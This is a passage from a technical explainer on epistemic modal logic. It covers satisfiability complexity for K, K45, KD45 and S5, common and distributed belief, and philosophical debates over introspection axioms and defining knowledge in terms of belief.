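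An agent with no information about twenty independent propositions considers over a million (2²⁰) combinations of truth values possible. But the formula "for each of the twenty, she does not know whether it is true" is satisfiable in a model with two worlds, one where all twenty are true and one where all are false. A formula of moderate length cannot require all the other combinations.

The argument also works for KD45. We can take a KD45 model to consist of a real world s and a nonempty set A of worlds that the agent considers possible at every world. We choose the worlds from A, and the induction is the same. If no subformula Kψ is false at s, we still keep one world of A so that the relation stays serial. (If φ contains no K at all, s with a loop is enough.) K45 doesn't require this extra world, because every Kψ is true at a world with no arrows. So the bound of m worlds holds for all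 three systems.

### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning within some fixed power of the input's length. It is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, however long that takes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently reduce every other problem in the class to it, so it is among the hardest in the class. Every NP problem is in PSPACE, and *Completeness and Complexity* calls it a conjecture that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP.

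Satisfiability in one-agent S5 is in NP because a satisfiable formula of length m is true somewhere in a model with at most m worlds, each accessible from every other, and such a model can be checked quickly. At most m basic propositions matter, so writing the model down takes at most about m² steps, and checking the formula in it takes time proportional to m³. The problem is also at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because a formula without the operator K is satisfiable in S5 exactly when it is true on some row of its truth table. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that propositional satisfiability is NP-complete. Satisfiability in S5 is therefore NP-complete too, as Richard Ladner first proved in 1977. The same result holds for KD45 and K45 because they also have small models.

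Adding one introspective agent to propositional logic therefore makes reasoning no harder, at least in this classification. Validity is still *co-NP-complete*, which means one can quickly check a proposed countermodel but may have no quick way to confirm that none exists. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that this already holds for propositional formulas, which makes it implausible that a real agent knows every valid one.

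System K is PSPACE-complete, also by Ladner's work. Its formulas can demand far more worlds than they have symbols. With basic propositions p₁ to pₙ, consider a formula that makes these two demands:

- At every world i steps from s, for i from 0 to n − 1, the agent considers both pᵢ₊₁ and ¬pᵢ₊₁ possible.
- Once a path of arrows has reached a world with pᵢ or ¬pᵢ at step i, the later worlds on the path keep that truth value, up to step n.

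System K can express both demands, because putting i copies of the operator K in front of a formula makes it apply to exactly the worlds i steps away. The first demand splits every path in two at each step, and the second keeps the branches from merging, so there must be 2ⁿ different worlds at step n. For n = 20, a formula of a few thousand symbols requires over a million worlds.

No model with an introspective agent satisfies this formula, even for n = 2. At s she considers p₁ possible, and by the second demand Kp₁ is true at any accessible world where p₁ is true. By introspection, Kp₁ would then be true at s too, but at s she also considers ¬p₁ possible.

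Polynomial memory is enough for system K because an algorithm can explore a tree of worlds one branch at a time, reusing the memory for each new branch. No branch needs to be longer than the greatest number of K operators nested inside one another. With a fixed limit on nesting, the whole tree has only polynomially many worlds, and the problem is NP-complete. *Generalized Modal Satisfiability* (2008) cites Halpern for this result and for S4, which stays PSPACE-complete under the same limit. S4 models are transitive, so a single K reaches every later world, and limiting the nesting does not limit the length of the branches.

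### Negative introspection closes the gap

K45 adds positive and negative introspection to K, and *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) attributes the drop from PSPACE to NP to negative introspection (K5). For a system made up of K1, K2, the two rules and any selection from K3 to K6, satisfiability is NP-complete if the selection includes K5 and PSPACE-complete if it does not. Positive introspection does not lower the complexity by itself, since S4 includes it and is still PSPACE-complete. Halpern and Rêgo remark that the result follows easily from known techniques but that nobody seems to have pointed it out before.

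The added cases are those with K5 but neither K3 nor K4. In a Euclidean model, the worlds accessible from s all belong to one cluster, but s may have arrows to only part of it. For each Kψ that is false at s, we again choose an accessible world where ψ is false. For each Kψ that is true at s but false in the cluster, we choose a world in the cluster that s has no arrow to and where ψ is false. We choose at most one world for each subformula Kψ, so m worlds are again enough.

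(The paper chooses the additional world only when KKψ also occurs in φ. This misses a world that the formula Kp ∧ ¬K(q ∨ Kp) requires, but dropping the restriction repairs the proof without changing the count.)

In the conference version of the paper, Halpern and Rêgo go further and state that satisfiability is NP-complete for any modal logic that includes negative introspection. The known results also fit this pattern when the symmetry axiom is added. *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* (2022) collects these results for fourteen of the fifteen logics that can be built from K3 to K6 and symmetry, leaving out only the logic with just K6 and symmetry. The six in which K5 is provable are NP-complete, and the other eight are PSPACE-complete.

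The paper also considers recursion operators, which define a property in terms of itself. Adding them to K raises the problem to EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. With K5 and one agent, the problem stays NP-complete, which further supports Halpern and Rêgo's account.

Moshe Vardi had given a different explanation in 1989, tracing the gap to the principle that an agent who knows p and knows q also knows p ∧ q. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete with this principle and NP-complete without it. The two explanations are compatible, because they start from system K and change different things. Refuting Kψ in system K requires a world where ψ is false and everything the agent knows is true. Vardi drops the principle, so ψ can be compared with one item of knowledge at a time. Halpern and Rêgo keep it and add an axiom under which one cluster supplies all the worlds. Since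 Vardi's principle is valid on every frame, only Halpern and Rêgo's change yields logics that can still be modelled with accessibility relations.

### Several agents

Suppose there are n agents, with operators Kᵢ and relations Rᵢ. The completeness theorems still hold. In the canonical model, V/Kᵢ defines agent i's arrows, and the rest of the proof applies to each agent separately. *Completeness and Complexity* proves the theorems in this form for K, KD45 and S5. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, by Halpern and Rêgo, states a theorem for any number of agents that includes K45, and describes it as well known. The bound of 2ᵐ worlds also still holds, so the systems remain decidable.

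The simplified one-agent models do not work for several agents. Each agent's relation still consists of clusters and worlds outside them. But from a world in agent 1's cluster, agent 2's arrows can lead to new worlds, and agent 1's arrows can lead from those to more new worlds. Introspection concerns only an agent's beliefs about her own beliefs, so it does not limit how long a path can keep switching between agents.

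The formula that forces a tree of 2ⁿ worlds therefore works again with two agents. In KD45, K₁, K₁K₂, K₁K₂K₁ and so on replace K, KK, KKK and so on, so that the agents alternate. In S5, every world is accessible from itself, so the formula also needs basic propositions that mark the level of each world. Without them, its conditions for one level would also apply to earlier levels.

With two or more agents, satisfiability in KD45 and S5 is PSPACE-complete, as it is for K. Halpern and Moses proved these results in their 1992 paper. *Complexity results for modal logic with recursion via translations and tableaux* (2023) points out that they did so only for K, T, S4, KD45 and S5. That list omits K45, but the 2022 paper on recursion gives the same result for every combination of K3 to K6. *Completeness and Complexity* concludes that one cannot hope for a theorem prover guaranteed to answer quickly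 on every input.

### Common knowledge

With several agents, one can also ask what a group knows. Let E(φ) mean that everyone in the group knows φ. *Common knowledge* of φ, written C(φ), means that E(φ), E(E(φ)) and so on without end all hold. In a model, C(φ) is true at a world s if φ is true at every world reachable from s in one or more steps, where each step follows an arrow of any agent in the group.

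Although the definition involves infinitely many conditions, two axioms and a rule are enough to describe it:

- E(φ) is equivalent to the conjunction of Kᵢφ for all agents i in the group.
- C(φ) → E(φ ∧ C(φ)).
- From φ → E(ψ ∧ φ), infer φ → C(ψ).

The rule is a form of induction. If φ guarantees that everyone knows both ψ and φ, then φ still holds one step later, and so ψ holds at every step. The rule also gives common knowledge positive introspection, even if the agents lack it. The second axiom gives C(φ) → E(C(φ)), and applying the rule with C(φ) in place of both φ and ψ gives C(φ) → C(C(φ)).

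Adding these principles to any of the systems gives a complete system for the same class of models, but the usual canonical model proof fails. The problem is the infinite set containing ¬C(p) and E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on. Any finite part of this set is satisfiable, because p may first fail at a world more steps away than that part covers. The whole set is therefore consistent, yet no world can satisfy all of it. So the four systems lose strong completeness when C is added.

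The proof uses the finite models instead. Each world in these models is a finite set of formulas, so a single formula can describe it. A disjunction of such descriptions describes exactly the worlds where C(ψ) is true, and the induction rule applies to this disjunction.

Testing formulas with C is EXPTIME-complete. It therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, since some problems in EXPTIME cannot be solved in polynomial time. For the problems in the table's first two columns, the belief that no such algorithm exists rests on conjectures.

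| System | One agent | Two or more agents | Two or more agents, with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| K45 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| KD45 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| S5 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The K45 entry in the last column is based on the textbook's remark that its results for KD45 carry over with very little change. For one agent with positive introspection, C means the same as K. In system K, testing formulas that contain C is EXPTIME-complete even for one agent, because Kp covers only the worlds one step away, while C(p) also covers those any number of steps further on.

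### Common belief

If each agent's relation is an equivalence relation, so is the relation for C, which means common knowledge obeys all the laws of S5. If each agent's beliefs obey KD45, their common belief satisfies K4 and K6 but can lack negative introspection.

Suppose a model has three worlds, s, t and u. From s, agent 1 has an arrow only to t, and agent 2 has an arrow only to u. From t and from u, each agent has only a loop. Both relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean. Let p mean that the bridge is open, and let it be true only at t.

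At s, agent 1 believes that the bridge is open and that this is common belief. Agent 2 believes that the bridge is closed and that this is common belief. C(p) is false at s because p is false at u. But C(p) is true at t, where both agents consider only t possible, so C(¬C(p)) is false at s. The agents have no common belief that the bridge is open, but they don't commonly believe that they lack it, because agent 1 believes they have it. The relation for C has arrows from s to t and from s to u but none from t to u, so it is not Euclidean.

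One consequence of K5 still holds for common belief. If an agent's arrow leads to a world, that world has a loop for the same agent, so C(C(φ) → φ) is valid. The agents commonly believe that whatever they commonly believe is true, just as a single agent believes that whatever she believes is true. The logician Andreas Herzig conjectured that adding this axiom to K4, K6 and the basic principles gives a complete system for common belief in a language with C as its only operator.

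*Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes 2025) proves that it does not. With two agents, common belief has a further property: whenever the relation for C has arrows from s to three worlds, it also has an arrow from s to some world with arrows to at least two of the three. This is because a path of individual arrows leads from s to each of the three worlds, and with only two agents, two of these paths must begin with an arrow of the same agent. By the Euclidean condition, the first worlds on those two paths have arrows to each other, so the relation for C has arrows from either of them to the ends of both paths.

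This fails with three agents if each agent has an arrow from s to a different world and those worlds have only loops. The general principle for n agents concerns n + 1 worlds, so the logic of common belief depends on the number of agents, even though C is its only operator and no formula mentions an agent. Ågotnes proves that adding this principle makes Herzig's list complete. If the models may have any finite number of agents, the list is complete without it. The result for K45 agents is the same, but without K6.

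### Pooled beliefs

*Distributed knowledge* is what a group would know if its members pooled their information. If agent 1 knows p and agent 2 knows that p implies q, then q is distributed knowledge, even if neither agent knows it. In a model, D(φ) is true at s if φ is true at every world that all the agents consider possible at s, because pooling lets the group rule out any world that one member can rule out. Adding D to the language does not change the complexity of any of the systems.

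Distributed knowledge, D, satisfies K2 and whichever of K3, K4 and K5 the individual agents satisfy. Two further axioms complete the system. One makes D the same as K for a group with one member, and the other gives a group at least the distributed knowledge of any smaller group inside it.

The axiom that fails is K6. In the bridge example, agent 1 considers only t possible at s, and agent 2 considers only u possible. Each agent's beliefs are consistent, but no world is possible for both, so D(false) is true at s. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013), which concerns agreement between agents with mistaken beliefs, uses the term "interpersonal belief credibility" for the condition that D(false) is true at no world. D(false) cannot be true in S5, because every agent considers the actual world possible. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* treats databases as agents, expects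 conflicts between them, and assumes K6 for each database but not for the group.

Pooled belief has the opposite defect to common belief. Its relation is the intersection of the agents' relations, which is transitive and Euclidean if theirs are, but need not be serial even if theirs are. For a group of two or more KD45 agents, the laws of D alone are exactly those of K45. Any formula that K45 does not prove fails in a model with a real world s and a set A of worlds accessible from s. If A is nonempty, we can give every agent the relation of that model. If A is empty, we can let two agents at s each consider a different world possible, as in the bridge example, so that D behaves at s as K does at a world with no arrows.

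## Which system fits knowledge, and which fits belief?

The pooled beliefs of a group provably obey K45, because the definition of pooling fixes their accessibility relation. No definition fixes the relation for what a person knows or believes, so one has to judge the axioms themselves, which philosophers have argued about for years. *Completeness and Complexity* holds that there is no single "true" notion of knowledge and that the right axioms depend on the application.

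The chapter opens with an Arabian proverb about four kinds of men: the wise man knows and knows that he knows, the sleeper knows but doesn't know that he knows, the simple man doesn't know and knows that he doesn't, and the fool doesn't know and doesn't know that he doesn't. The axioms K4 and K5 rule out the sleeper and the fool respectively, so an S5 agent is either wise or simple about any given proposition.

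### Logical omniscience

Because all four systems contain K2 and generalization, their agents know everything that follows from what they know. An agent who knows the rules of sudoku and the numbers printed in a puzzle would therefore know its solution. As shown earlier, no choice of accessibility relation avoids this.

The usual defence is that K stands for an idealised kind of knowledge. *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, an online textbook, calls it *implicit knowledge*: an agent implicitly knows whatever follows from the things she knows, even if she hasn't noticed. For example, if she knows the rules and clues of a sudoku, she implicitly knows its solution, even if she never finishes it. On this reading K2 and generalization are harmless, but Kφ can be true even if she couldn't answer a question about φ or act on it. Economists and computer scientists often accept this, since they want to study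 agents who reason perfectly about their information.

Other logicians change the truth clause for K. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to do so:

- One can simply list the formulas that the agent knows at each world. This can describe any agent, but it explains nothing about why she knows those formulas.
- One can require awareness as well as truth in all accessible worlds. An agent who has never thought about p then does not know p ∨ ¬p.
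- One can give the agent an algorithm and let her know φ if the algorithm answers "yes" to φ.
- One can add "impossible" worlds where the laws of logic fail. If the agent considers such a world possible, a tautology can be false there, and then she does not know it.

In the awareness logic of Fagin and Halpern, an agent *explicitly* knows φ if she implicitly knows it and is aware of it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a stricter notion, on which an agent can implicitly know φ and be aware of it without explicitly knowing it. In this logic, K4 holds for both kinds of knowledge, but K5 holds only for implicit knowledge. By the paper's own account, the logic does little to answer the other common complaint about S5, that real people are not so introspective.

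### K3 and the difference between knowledge and belief

Fred, the father who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs, might say that he *knows* Harry is drug-free. Harry is drug-free in every world Fred considers possible. But if Harry does take drugs, K3 fails, and most philosophers would say that Fred only believes this. To model Fred's state of mind, one drops K3 and usually adds K6, so that his beliefs can be false but not inconsistent.

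Hardly anyone disputes K3 as a principle about knowledge, but Alonzo Church pointed out a surprising consequence: if there is any truth an agent does not know, there is also a truth she could not possibly know. Suppose p is true and she does not know it, so p ∧ ¬Kp is true. If she knew this conjunction, she would know both halves, which gives Kp and K¬Kp. By K3, K¬Kp implies ¬Kp, which contradicts Kp, so she cannot know the conjunction. For belief, the earlier argument about Moore's sentence needed K4 and K6 instead of K3.

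### Does an agent who knows something know that she knows it?

Hintikka defended K4 in 1962 without appealing to introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone who claims to know φ commits herself to φ whatever she learns later. So in every world she considers possible, she knows at least as much as she does now. She therefore knows φ in all of those worlds, which makes KKφ true.

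Whether this is convincing depends on what knowledge is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* contrasts internalist and externalist theories. On an internalist theory, knowledge is true belief based on adequate reasons, and the agent can tell by reflection whether her reasons are adequate, which makes K4 plausible. On an externalist theory such as Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it. The agent may have no idea that the process is reliable, and then it is hard to see how she would know that she knows.

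Timothy Williamson's argument against K4 does not depend on this choice. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets it out with all its premises. Mr Magoo looks at a tree and can judge its height only to within an inch. The tree is 100 inches tall. Let pᵢ mean that it is i inches tall, and assume the following:

- Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
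- He can never rule out a height one inch below the true one, so pᵢ₊₁ → ¬K¬pᵢ for every i. If he looked at a tree of i + 1 inches and judged that its height was not i, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree of exactly i inches, and been wrong.
- He knows that his eyesight has this margin for error.

With K4, we can now argue as follows:

1. K¬p₀, by assumption.
2. KK¬p₀, from line 1 by K4.
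3. K(K¬p₀ → ¬p₁), because he knows his margin for error.
4. K¬p₁, from lines 2 and 3 by K2.

Line 4 is line 1 with the height raised by an inch. After 100 rounds we get K¬p₁₀₀, which by K3 means that the tree is not 100 inches tall. But the tree is 100 inches tall, so Williamson concludes that K4 is false.

In Williamson's model of the example, each world is a height, and the accessible worlds are the height itself and its two neighbours. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. At 100 inches Magoo knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall, because he considers only 99, 100 and 101 possible. But he does not know that he knows it, because at 99 inches he would consider 98 possible. Each additional K in front of a formula extends the range of heights at which the formula must hold by one inch in each direction. So ¬p₀ (the tree is not 0 inches tall) is true at 100 inches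 with up to 99 K's in front of it, and false with 100.

Dutant finds this hard to accept. People can hardly tell the higher orders of knowledge apart, yet each would need a wider margin than the one before. The view would also mean that no possible being, however rational, could satisfy K4 for anything it knew inexactly.

Halpern replied in 2004 that a world should include Magoo's estimate as well as the height of the tree. Two worlds are then indistinguishable to him if he makes the same estimate in both. This is an equivalence relation, so S5 holds, including K4. His eyesight is still inexact. If he estimates 100 inches, he cannot rule out that the tree is 99, 100 or 101 inches tall. But Williamson's second assumption fails. If the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 101, he considers 100, 101 and 102 possible. He therefore knows that the tree is not 99 inches tall, although it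 is only one inch taller. This judgement is safe in the sense that he could not have made that estimate of a 99-inch tree.

Dutant accepts the new margin for error but not Halpern's conclusion that K4 always holds, because Magoo may also be wrong about his own estimates. Suppose he estimates 100 inches, and so knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall. If, as far as he can tell, he might have estimated 99, he cannot rule out being in a state where he would not know this, so he does not know that he knows it. On this view, K4 holds if an agent's access to her own state is exact, and can fail otherwise.

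Another reply objects to using the margin for error 100 times, not to the margin itself. Sharon and Spectre, in *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008), argue that Williamson's main premise is ambiguous. On their reading, Magoo knows that if he can *see* that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. Line 4 is something he has inferred, not seen, so the premise does not apply to it and the argument stops after one round.

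Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, agrees that the argument stops there but does not want separate knowledge operators for perception and reflection. With n kinds of knowledge, there are n³ possible versions of K4 to accept or reject. Cohen's parallel case involves only testimony. Aya tells her students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, her co-teacher, tells them that if they know from Aya that there is no quiz on some day, there is none on the next day either. The students can rule out a quiz on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, because they did not learn about Tuesday from Aya alone.

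Williamson could answer that all knowledge needs some margin for error, including what Magoo infers. Cohen grants this but points out that the same margin need not apply to every kind of knowledge. Nobody has said what the margin would be for knowledge that mixes eyesight, testimony and inference, and Williamson's argument needs a margin for every round.

So the tree is a counterexample to K4 only if the margin depends on the height alone and also applies to inferred knowledge. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, also give a positive argument for K4 that they think works even on externalist theories. It starts from the idea that we find out about our own attitudes to p by thinking about p, not about ourselves.

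The textbook describes another such account, on which a belief state must *indicate* p. This means that conditions are normal, and that p is true in every world where conditions are normal and the agent is in that state. The second part, if true at all, is true at every world. So if the state indicates p, it also indicates p in every other normal world where she is in it, and it therefore indicates that it indicates p. K4 follows, but K5 does not. When conditions are abnormal she knows nothing, and so she does not know that she does not know p. (Taken literally, she does not know even tautologies then, so the account also violates generalization.)

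### Does an agent who does not know something know that she does not?

Suppose it is raining, but a bad forecast has convinced the agent that it is dry and that she knows it is dry. She does not know it is dry, by K3, because it is false. K5 then implies that she knows she does not know it, yet she believes that she does. K5 therefore fails for anyone who mistakes a false belief for knowledge.

This objection can be easy to overlook in everyday English, because "She doesn't know that it is raining" suggests that it is raining. We therefore tend to test K5 on facts that someone has missed, whereas the proposition she does not know in the counterexample is false.

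Hintikka rejected K5 for the same reason that he accepted K4. If a world where the agent has learned more counts as possible for her now, the accessibility relation cannot be symmetric, because her present ignorance is no longer possible from that world. A reflexive Euclidean relation is symmetric, so K5 fails. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses a similar relation to model what players know about each other's strategies. In each state a player considers possible, she is informed about all the strategies she is informed about now, and possibly others. These models validate K4 but not K5.

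K5 is also harder to satisfy for a reasoner with limited time and memory, as *Axioms for Knowledge and Belief* (1994) notes. An agent can confirm that she knows φ by finding one derivation of it from what she knows, but to confirm that she doesn't know φ, she has to establish that no such derivation exists.

Without K5, an agent can be ignorant of her own ignorance, but in S4 she can never know this about herself. Let Iφ mean that she does not know whether φ, which is ¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ. Then IIφ means that she does not know whether she is ignorant about φ. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (2025), which extends results by Kit Fine, proves that K(IIφ) is never true in an S4 model:

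1. Suppose K(IIφ) is true at s. By K3, IIφ is true at s, so some accessible world u has ¬Iφ.
2. At u she therefore knows φ or knows ¬φ. By K4 she knows that she does, so K¬Iφ is true at u.
3. But K(IIφ) is true at s, so IIφ is true at u, and she does not know there whether Iφ. This contradicts step 2.

In S5 the formula IIφ is never true, because the agent always knows whether she is ignorant of φ's truth value. K5 also rules out this second-order ignorance, while S4 allows it but implies that the agent can never know she has it.

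Halpern and Moses defend S5 for a kind of knowledge that an outside observer ascribes. For example, a processor in a computer network has a *local state*, which contains its input and the messages received so far, while a *global state* describes the whole network. The processor "knows" φ if φ is true in every global state compatible with its local state. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation on global states, so all the axioms of S5 hold.

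For example, suppose a processor has sent a message and has received no acknowledgement. The message arrived in some of the global states compatible with the processor's local state and got lost in others, so the processor does not know that it arrived. Its local state is the same in all of these global states, so it also knows that it does not know. The actual global state is always among them, so the processor cannot know anything false. Logical omniscience is not a problem here, since the person analysing the network does the reasoning.

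The external notion of knowledge gives odd results when applied to people. Suppose Fred's information does not rule out that Harry takes drugs. Fred then does not know that Harry is drug-free, and by K5 he knows that he does not know it, even if he firmly insists that he does. S5 therefore fits the information a person has better than what the person concludes from it. Researchers who accept the objections to K5 but like the other axioms have mostly worked with S4.

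### K45 or KD45 for belief?

The objections to K4 and K5 are much weaker when K means belief. Williamson's argument uses K3 and a margin for error, and neither is a requirement on belief. The agent who trusts the bad forecast believes that it is dry, so K5 does not apply to that belief. Many logicians therefore accept both axioms for implicit belief, although Wolfgang Lenzen has objected to K4 here too.

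K6 is harder to assess. Some people, as mentioned earlier, hold two incompatible beliefs without combining them. KD45 implies that there are no such people, and K45 implies that they believe everything, so neither system describes them. Describing them would require weakening K2.

A good argument from probability supports K6 for an ideal agent. If believing something means giving it probability 1, she cannot believe a contradiction, because a contradiction has probability 0. Halpern proves that the laws of this kind of certainty are those of KD45 when one probability function covers all worlds. If every world also has positive probability, whatever she believes is true, and the laws become those of S5.

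A probability threshold below 1 would not work for belief. Suppose an agent believed everything to which she gave a probability of at least 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, she would believe of each ticket that it will lose, but she would not believe that they will all lose. Even system K rules this out, because it proves that an agent who believes several things also believes their conjunction.

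Knowledge bases, programs that store information and answer questions about it, are a simpler case. We can describe a knowledge base by the set A of worlds that agree with everything its users have told it. It answers "yes" to φ if φ is true in every world in A. Users can tell it false things, so the actual world may lie outside A, and K3 fails. K4 and K5 hold because A is the same whichever world is actual, and A settles every question about what the knowledge base believes. Halpern cites work from 1984 that used KD45 for this reason.

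If users enter contradictory information, A is empty and the answer to every question is "yes". K45 has models in which A is empty, but KD45 does not. A designer who can guarantee consistent input can therefore use KD45, while K45 also covers a database that contains contradictions.

### How knowledge and belief can collapse into one

S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief are a popular pair. To combine them, we use K for knowledge and B for belief, each with its own accessibility relation, and add principles that link the two. Two links look plausible:

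- Kφ → Bφ. Whatever the agent knows, she also believes.
- Bφ → BKφ. If she believes something, she believes that she knows it.

The second link goes back to Lenzen and fits a strong sense of "believe" that leaves no room for doubt. But with K5 for knowledge and K6 for belief, the two links make belief the same as knowledge:

1. ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, by K5 for knowledge.
2. K¬Kφ → B¬Kφ, because knowing implies believing.
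3. B¬Kφ → ¬BKφ, by K6 for belief.
4. BKφ → Kφ, from lines 1 to 3 by propositional logic.
5. Bφ → BKφ, by the second link.
6. Bφ → Kφ, from lines 4 and 5.

With the first link, Bφ and Kφ are now equivalent, so by K3 the agent has no false beliefs. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this result in 1986. Line 4 does not depend on the second link and is already implausible, because it means that nobody can wrongly believe she knows something. Frans Voorbraak drew attention to this line in 1993.

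Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that the collapse needs all four principles, so giving up any one of them avoids it. The results differ a good deal:

| Principle given up | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| K5 for knowledge | The agent can wrongly believe that she knows φ. |
| K6 for belief | She can believe φ without knowing it, but only if she believes everything. |
| Kφ → Bφ, for formulas that contain K or B | She can know that she does not know φ and still believe that she knows it. |
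| Bφ → BKφ | She can have false beliefs, but she cannot wrongly believe that she knows something. |

The second row follows from lines 1, 2 and 5. If she believes φ without knowing it, she believes both Kφ and ¬Kφ, and therefore believes everything. So giving up K6 does not help with ordinary false beliefs.

Halpern proposed the restriction in the third row in 1996. It blocks line 2, since ¬Kφ contains an operator, but knowing a plain fact still implies believing it. The result makes little sense for a person with one coherent view of herself. It makes more sense if K is the external notion, since Fred can then have information that shows he does not know, yet fail to take it in.

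Fred believes that Harry is drug-free and also believes that he himself knows it, so the fourth row does not fit him. It suits an agent who is more modest about her beliefs.

### Weakening K5: S4.2 and S4.4

Giving up K5 does not have to mean going all the way down to S4. S4.4 adds to S4 a version of K5 for true formulas only:

(φ ∧ ¬Kφ) → K¬Kφ.

This blocks the counterexample about the forecast, where the formula she did not know was false. But it fails in the kind of case that Edmund Gettier made famous. Suppose someone is looking at the only real barn in a valley full of fake ones. Her belief that it is a barn is true, but most philosophers would say she does not know it, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. She thinks she knows it, so she does not know that she lacks this knowledge.

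S4.2, which is weaker than S4.4, adds to S4 the axiom ◊Kφ → K◊φ. This axiom matches the "diamond property" that any two worlds accessible from s have access to a common world. An argument for S4.2 starts from the two links above, K6 for belief, and the principle ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ, which says that if she does not believe something, she knows that she does not believe it. Together they imply that Bφ is equivalent to ◊Kφ, so she believes something exactly when she does not know that she does not know it.

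To show that Bφ implies ◊Kφ, suppose Bφ. The second link gives BKφ, so by K6 she does not believe ¬Kφ. By the first link, she then does not know ¬Kφ, which means ◊Kφ. For the converse, suppose ¬Bφ. Then K¬Bφ. The first link gives ¬Bφ → ¬Kφ, so by generalization and K2 she also knows ¬Kφ, and ◊Kφ is false.

We can now replace B with ◊K in K6. The formula Bφ → ¬B¬φ becomes ◊Kφ → K◊φ, which is the S4.2 axiom. (In S5, ◊Kφ is equivalent to Kφ, which is another way to see the collapse.)

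The barn example has an S4.2 model with three worlds. In s she is looking at the real barn among the fakes, in r she is looking at a fake, and in t she is looking at an ordinary barn in an ordinary valley. Each world is accessible from itself, r and t are accessible from s, and t is accessible from r. At t she knows that she is looking at a barn. At s she believes this, because t is accessible and she knows it there. Her belief at s is true, but it is not knowledge, because r is also accessible, so the S4.4 axiom fails at s.

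*A General Theory of Propositional Modal Bundled Modalities* (2026) uses S4.2 in this way to study belief without knowledge, Bφ ∧ ¬Kφ. In these models, this formula is equivalent to BKφ ∧ ¬Kφ, which means that the agent believes she knows φ but does not know it. The paper calls this "Dunning-Kruger ignorance".

Lenzen argued for S4.2 as the logic of knowledge, and Franz von Kutschera argued for S4.4. Van der Hoek preferred S4.3, which lies between them. All three include K4. In *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection*, Klein, Roy and Gratzl drop K4 from two logics that stem from Robert Stalnaker's work on knowledge and belief. The two logics are equivalent only with K4. Without it, the logic of belief stays the same in one, but in the other belief no longer obeys all the laws of system K, and a complete list of axioms for it needs an infinite hierarchy of conditions. Rejecting K4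 for knowledge can therefore also affect what one may assume about belief.

### Can one define knowledge in terms of belief?

In Plato's *Theaetetus* a speaker suggests that knowledge is justified true belief, a view that Gettier's 1963 paper convinced most philosophers is wrong. In *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009) ask whether the logics themselves allow knowledge to be defined in terms of belief. They assume KD45 for belief and two links, Kφ → Bφ and Bφ → KBφ. The second link means that an agent knows what she believes, and it replaces Bφ → BKφ, the link that led to the collapse.

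They distinguish three senses in which belief might define knowledge:

- *Explicit definition*: the combined logic proves that Kp is equivalent to some formula containing B but not K.
- *Implicit definition*: the axioms leave room for only one knowledge operator, so that any two operators that satisfy them are provably equivalent.
- *Reduction*: one can add a definition of K to the logic of belief and derive all the laws of the combined logic, without adding any new laws of belief.

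An explicit definition exists exactly when the other two both do. In first-order logic, explicit and implicit definability coincide, but here they come apart:

| Logic of knowledge | Reduction | Implicit definition | Explicit definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | no | yes | no |
| S4.4 | yes, as true belief | no | no |

The implicit definition for S5 has a short proof. Suppose K and K′ both satisfy the axioms.

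1. Kφ → BKφ, by K4 and the first link.
2. BKφ → K′BKφ, by the second link for K′.
3. K′BKφ → K′Kφ, because BKφ → Kφ is provable (line 4 of the collapse).
4. K′Kφ → K′φ, by K3 for K.

So Kφ implies K′φ, and the same argument with K and K′ exchanged gives the converse.

In this combined logic, the S5 relation for knowledge must connect two worlds exactly when the agent has the same beliefs in both. In the false-belief version of the rain example, she believes that it is dry both in s, where it is raining, and in t, where it is dry. Since her beliefs are the same in both worlds, she cannot know at t that it is dry, although she is right. An S5 agent therefore knows only what is true in every world where she has the same beliefs, which is a very strict standard for knowledge about the weather.

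To show that there is no explicit definition, Halpern and colleagues use a model that amounts to this example with one more world, u, where the only belief arrow is a loop. At both t and u, it is dry and she believes that it is, and no formula about her beliefs distinguishes the two worlds. But at u she knows that it is dry, and at t she does not, because there is an arrow from s to t and none to u from any other world. The truth of belief formulas at t does not depend on that incoming arrow. S5 knowledge therefore cannot be reduced to belief either, because a reduction together with its implicit definition would give an explicit one.

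The condition that a reduction must add no laws of belief is important. Suppose we define Kφ as "either she believes φ, or φ is true and she believes ¬φ". An agent who wrongly believes ¬φ then knows both φ and ¬φ, so by K2 she knows a contradiction. Under this definition, that means she believes a contradiction, which K6 rules out. The definition therefore implicitly excludes false beliefs and turns belief into S5 knowledge.

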